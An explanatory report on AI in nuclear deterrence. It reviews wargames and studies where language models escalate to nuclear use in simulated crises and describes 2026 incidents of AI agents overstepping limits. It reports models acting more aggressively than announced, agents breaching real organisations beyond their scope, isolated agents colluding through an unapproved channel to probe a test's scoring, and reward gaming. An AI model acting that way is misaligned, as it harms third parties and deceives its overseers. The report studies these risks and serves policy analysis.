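Denial depends less than punishment on knowing who attacked. A backup power supply, for example, works whoever caused the blackout. The players' priorities included more resilient infrastructure, faster analysis of AI systems, and a plan for finding and shutting down infected machines. Such measures would discourage a human attacker who expected the attack to achieve little. Whether they would discourage a rogue AI depends on its goals and what it would lose by trying, which the players did not know. Many players thought an effective response might be almost impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the scenario.

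The exercise is useful because it shows that experienced people could not agree on a response that would be sensible whoever was to blame. It does not show how likely such an attack is or how hard it would be to trace, because the designers wrote both into the scenario.

Newer games have moved further towards using AI as an opponent. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran an Arctic crisis game in which defence attachés from NATO countries faced an adversary played by an off-the-shelf AI system. The institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) explains that the game was meant to test whether the AI could imitate a state believably, not to assess the attachés' decisions. CSIS's *Red Kraken* (2026) draws on a tabletop exercise about cyberattacks by AI agents and calls for more detailed games that vary the amount of warning, the order of attacks and the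 risk of escalation. Varying the warning time would be especially useful, because much of the case for automation depends on how badly people make decisions when they have only minutes.

### No direct test of an automated defence

None of these studies tests whether an attacker would hold back because a machine was running the defence. The Estonia experiment comes closest to measuring credibility, but it concerns an invader that threatens nuclear punishment to keep what it has taken. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that their findings may have some bearing on conventional deterrence, but leave the question to future research.

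The answer is probably different for denial, because attackers usually doubt whether the interceptors will hit, not whether anyone will fire them. Telling attackers that a computer is in charge might reassure them as easily as worry them. The findings would apply best to a defence that belongs to a distant ally.

One game did include a missile defence. In the second round of CSIS's exercise, Orange State intercepted half of Purple's cruise missiles, and the 20 that got through damaged a frigate, destroyed an ammunition depot and killed four of Green State's military advisers. Both groups read the same report, so the game could not show whether stopping 90% of the missiles would have kept Green calmer. It also could not show whether this would have deterred Purple, because the organisers had already decided that Purple would attack again.

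Another wargame, set in the Taiwan Strait, gave American players a new AI weapon that they could let fire by itself or use only to find targets. The players then learned that the president had set it to fully automatic and that it had misfired and killed Chinese personnel. The game tests how a defender uses such a weapon and copes with its mistakes, but not whether the weapon would have deterred China from acting in the first place.

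These studies are limited partly because researchers mostly recruit people from the defending side. British MPs can imagine how they would respond to Putin, but they are a poor substitute for Russian generals deciding whether to test NATO air defences. MPs are also closer to power than most participants in these studies, yet few would take part in a prime minister's decision about whether to risk nuclear war.

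Participants also know that nobody will die, and it is unclear which way this distorts the results. Real leaders might check a machine's advice far more carefully than a survey volunteer would, and be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But they would also be frightened, tired and short of time, and stress tends to make people rely more on automation. An officer who had worked with a reliable system for years might also trust it much more than someone who had watched it succeed four times.

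Wargames are also rarely repeated enough to show how often an outcome occurs. If a game is played once and ends in accidental escalation, the result is consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate as low as 5%. An article in War on the Rocks argues that games played only once or twice are valuable partly because they show how players reach their decisions, and that real consequences within the game make it more realistic than a survey. This is a good reason to take seriously the players who used autonomy as a signal or worried about blinding an enemy's algorithms, but it gives no basis for estimating how often a real crisis would go the same way.

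## How AI models behave in simulated crises and as agents

Experts are too busy and expensive to play the same wargame hundreds of times, but a computer can do it quickly. Researchers have therefore put large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to reply to prompts, in charge of imaginary countries. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that such games show how the models behave, not how people would. The models' behaviour matters for deterrence because armed forces have begun to use similar models for analysis and planning.

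### The first games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had each of five language models play eight countries at once for 14 simulated days. The countries chose from 27 actions, from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most aggressive was the only one developed without reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly.

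*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The scenario had no nuclear options, but the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected the models' choices. Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* reports that Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both studies, told Politico, "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation." She added that nobody really knew why.

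### Payne's nuclear tournament

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a longer game with newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each rival six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, described in words, that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side announced what it intended to do and then chose its actual move, which could be different. The side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

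In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level Payne calls tactical nuclear use, meaning the use of nuclear weapons on the battlefield. Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself:

| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
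| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

The first column may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. It appears to include every action above a certain rung of the ladder, and some of those actions are only threats. In one game, Claude chose a strategic nuclear threat because it would apply pressure "while staying below actual nuclear use".

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of nuclear threats and attacks, and more often escalated in return.

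GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of six appearances and lost all four games against other models. With one, it reached that level in all eight appearances and won six. Its opponents in the open-ended games expected it to do what it announced, but it announced restraint, which reassured them and threatened them very little. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, however, so Payne cannot completely separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

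Claude's announcements were misleading in a more dangerous way, because a government facing such a system would learn to trust it in minor disputes and then misjudge it in a serious one. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but at middle and high levels it acted more aggressively than it had announced in 70% and 60% of cases respectively. In *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne told Axios that he was surprised by how easily the models grasped the potential of deception.

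### Accidents that only went up

Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a side took a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three rungs higher. Only that side knew the change was accidental.

A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises this rule because accidents could only make things worse. The 46 accidents caused two of the three all-out wars, including both of those listed for GPT-5.2 in the table. The model had chosen a final warning in one and a larger campaign of tactical strikes in the other. Both choices were extreme, but neither was the all-out war recorded in the table.

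The post also objects to the headlines about nuclear use in 95% of games. By its reading of Payne's data, tactical strikes on military facilities and anything more severe made up at most 11% of any model's actions. Both figures can be correct because an average game had about 31 actions. If each action had an independent one-in-ten chance of being a nuclear attack, 96% of games would include at least one. The rate per action describes a model's habits more fairly, but the rate per game is more relevant to a real crisis, where one nuclear attack would be a catastrophe.

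After one of the accidents, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and that this gave it an opportunity. A system that reasons this way might not tell the other side that an action was a malfunction and not an order, even when doing so would calm the crisis.

### A game without a mission

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expected similar behaviour but did not find it at first. They work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In their game, AI models played Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with a long-running border dispute. The models set their own aims and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu.

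In the first version, the countries carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the countries again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game became nuclear.

Each version was run only a few times, and the model is not named. If there were three runs of each, and only the three with an assigned objective led to nuclear war, chance would produce that pattern about once in 84 times. So the objective probably mattered in this game, though it may matter less in others. If the players wrote their own moves in all three versions, the result also shows that a model can start a nuclear war without being given a list of violent options.

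This explanation is less reassuring than it sounds, because a government would give a model in a command system an objective, such as defending an island or regaining lost territory, rather than let it set its own aims. That is the condition under which League and Dawson's players used nuclear weapons.

### The model, the prompt or the game

Panda and Reddie blame the training data. The classic works of nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or stop a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in order to deter, and express their doubts in private. A model trained on public text may therefore learn that nuclear politics is more warlike than it really is.

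This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why models trained on much of the same literature behave so differently. In one of Payne's scenarios, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic nuclear threats in a 16-turn game. Payne suspects that training on human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that a deadline could override, but he cannot confirm this because he has no access to OpenAI's training records.

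Two larger studies help to separate the explanations. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last move of a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. Launching guaranteed a win without retaliation, and the prompt did not mention civilians or morality. Each model played each version 30 times. In English, when their side was level or already winning, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched and GPT-5.2 launched every time. The prompt and the game were identical, so this difference came from the models.

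Touchent also found that wording unrelated to nuclear weapons could greatly change how often a model launched. When its side was winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. With an added instruction to reason only in English, the rate for the English prompt rose to 93%. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it was 37%. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

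*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise real states in 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation. The models chose from a short list of options, with no score and no opponent, and gave about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but the models chose to threaten nuclear use in 8% to 22%.

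GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies:

| What the model had to do | How GPT-5.2 behaved |
|---|---|
| Advise a state, with nothing to win (Jensen and colleagues) | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Play a crisis without a deadline (Payne) | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 1 of 6 appearances |
| Play a crisis with a deadline (Payne) | Reached it in 8 of 8 appearances |
| Make the last move when launching wins for certain (Touchent) | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs |

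The same model went from almost never using nuclear weapons to almost always using them. Touchent's comparison shows that the choice of model matters, and this one shows that the task matters at least as much. Whether AI is prone to escalate therefore depends on which model is used and what it has been told to do.

The list of options itself may matter less. Jensen and colleagues reran some prompts and let the models reject every option and propose their own. In the escalation scenarios, the models did so in 12 of 64 answers. Across all subjects tested, most of the alternatives they proposed were close to an option already on the list.

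Nobody appears to have published an independent rerun of Payne's tournament, although he has put the code online. Elbaum and Panter (2025) partially replicated Rivera and colleagues' game in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, using one small model and running each version ten times. When they told the model to write down strategies for de-escalation before it acted, its average escalation score fell by 57% and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Making its output less random reduced the score by up to 48%, and giving it a summary of research on escalation reduced the score by 8%.

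Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their result is encouraging because the fix takes only a sentence or two. But if one extra sentence can make a model much less aggressive, another might make it much more so, and a staff officer working through a crisis may not know what effect a given sentence will have.

League and Dawson propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times, varying whether the players receive an objective and whether they choose from a menu. This experiment could settle much of the dispute. None of the existing games measured whether a model would hold back because it expected a defence to stop its attack, so they provide little evidence on deterrence by denial. Adding a missile defence of varying quality to the same experiment would begin to provide that evidence.

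### Agents that went beyond their orders

In a wargame, a model can affect only the simulation. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, to carry out a task in many steps, so it can take real actions that nobody asked for.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that had been set up incorrectly. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

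METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a brief investigation of the Hugging Face case in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages through an unapproved channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than stealing the answers.

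The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured this kind of behaviour in a simulation. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), an early version of GPT-6 Astra completed attacks that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so its rate describes the underlying model, not the product that customers use. The figures count only completed attacks, so Sol may have been less inclined to go beyond its task, or it may have tried about as often and failed more.

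### Mistake, score or another aim

An agent that misunderstands its instructions might mistake a real company's network for part of an exercise. Clearer instructions should fix this. An agent that exploits its scoring system understands the task but does whatever raises its score, so its developers have to change what they reward. An agent with an aim of its own would keep pursuing it even with clear instructions and no reward for doing so.

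Anthropic's incidents look most like misunderstandings, because the tests were set up incorrectly. METR's finding looks more like an agent exploiting its score, since an agent that knows how the scoring works can get a higher mark. The attacks in AISI's simulation are harder to classify. Going through a third party may simply have been a shortcut to finishing the task. None of these cases shows that an agent had a lasting aim of its own.

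Researchers could test why an agent attacks outside targets by repeating the task, first with an explicit ban on those targets and then with a score that gives no credit for reaching them. If the attacks stop after the ban, the agent had probably misunderstood its limits. If they stop only when the score changes, it was exploiting the score. If they continue in both cases, it may have another aim.

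The distinction between a badly designed reward and a learned goal can blur over time. An agent that is rewarded thousands of times for high scores during training might learn to look for the scoring system in every task, including tasks that have none. That would be a learned goal of the kind described in the theory of goal divergence, even though it came from a badly designed reward.

A government that finds a rival's AI agent inside its air defence network has to work out whether anyone ordered the intrusion.

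### What carries over to defence systems

These findings have very little bearing on the interceptors now in service. Patriot's software applies fixed rules to radar tracks. It cannot browse the web or decide to attack a third country's computers.

The findings are more relevant to the software that governments want to use to direct interceptors, such as Golden Dome's planned command system, and to the tools that advise leaders. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official at the White House, imagines AI that detects an attack sooner, recommends options and tracks which targets have been destroyed. Chris McGuire, another former official, says AI has to be used throughout nuclear command and control, as long as the president makes the initial decision to use nuclear weapons.

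Vaddi also imagines that, decades from now, a president might approve one general option and leave autonomous systems already in the region to find the targets. The president would then rely on those systems to stay within the limits of the order, something the agents in 2026 failed to do.

An advisory tool raises a different problem because it may give leaders false confidence in their information. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns of this risk for AI in nuclear command and the systems connected to it, and Jensen and colleagues show how it could happen. They asked each model every question five times, and for 24% of the escalation questions a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some runs but not in others. An officer who asked only once would see one answer with a reason, and no sign that asking again might produce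 the opposite answer.

The Hugging Face case shows a risk in using AI agents to check one another, as the algorithms in Lowther and McGiffin's plan for automatic retaliation would. Agents built on the same model share its tendencies, and the agents in that case also found a way to communicate.

Unrequested attacks threaten assurance more than they threaten defence, because an agent can do its assigned job well and still attack someone it should have left alone. For illustration, if an agent running a country's cyber defences broke into a rival's network without orders in 6.3% of crises, the chance of at least one such attack in three crises would be about 18%. At a rate of 29.2%, it would be about 65%. A deployed system with its safeguards on should make such attacks much less often, but a rival could not easily check that it did.

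### The case for optimism

Some models have shown more restraint than their designers asked for. Claude Opus 4.6 gave up a certain, risk-free win in all 60 of its English runs when launching was unnecessary, and League and Dawson's players avoided war until Red received a mission. Jensen and colleagues' models also chose to use nuclear weapons less often than the people without AI advice in the student experiment on nuclear warning, though the scenarios and options were too different for a fair comparison. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with experts directly and found that the models could be more aggressive.

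The LessWrong post suggests using this restraint by letting an AI system object to a human decision to escalate but never escalate on its own. Such a system could help in a false alarm, but it would weaken deterrence if a rival believed it might veto a justified response.

In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how wars might escalate, but thinks that reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good. Studying escalation in peacetime is a sensible use because analysts have time to run a model repeatedly and notice when its answers change.

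Engineers can also limit what a system can do. A model that can only label radar tracks cannot break into other computer systems, whatever goals it has learned. This is the best available protection, though the model can still mislabel tracks. Limiting a model this way also conflicts with the reason for buying a general-purpose one, which is its ability to combine many kinds of information and deal with situations nobody planned for.

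Testing has already caught some of these problems. AISI measured the unrequested attacks in a simulation, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. But tests help only if they include the conditions that change a model's behaviour. An evaluator who had seen only Payne's open-ended games would have judged GPT-5.2 the most restrained of the three models, perhaps too restrained to be useful. Under deadlines, which every missile attack imposes, the same model reached the level of nuclear use every time. METR also found that agents try to work out how a test is scored, and such agents may learn to pass it without becoming any safer.
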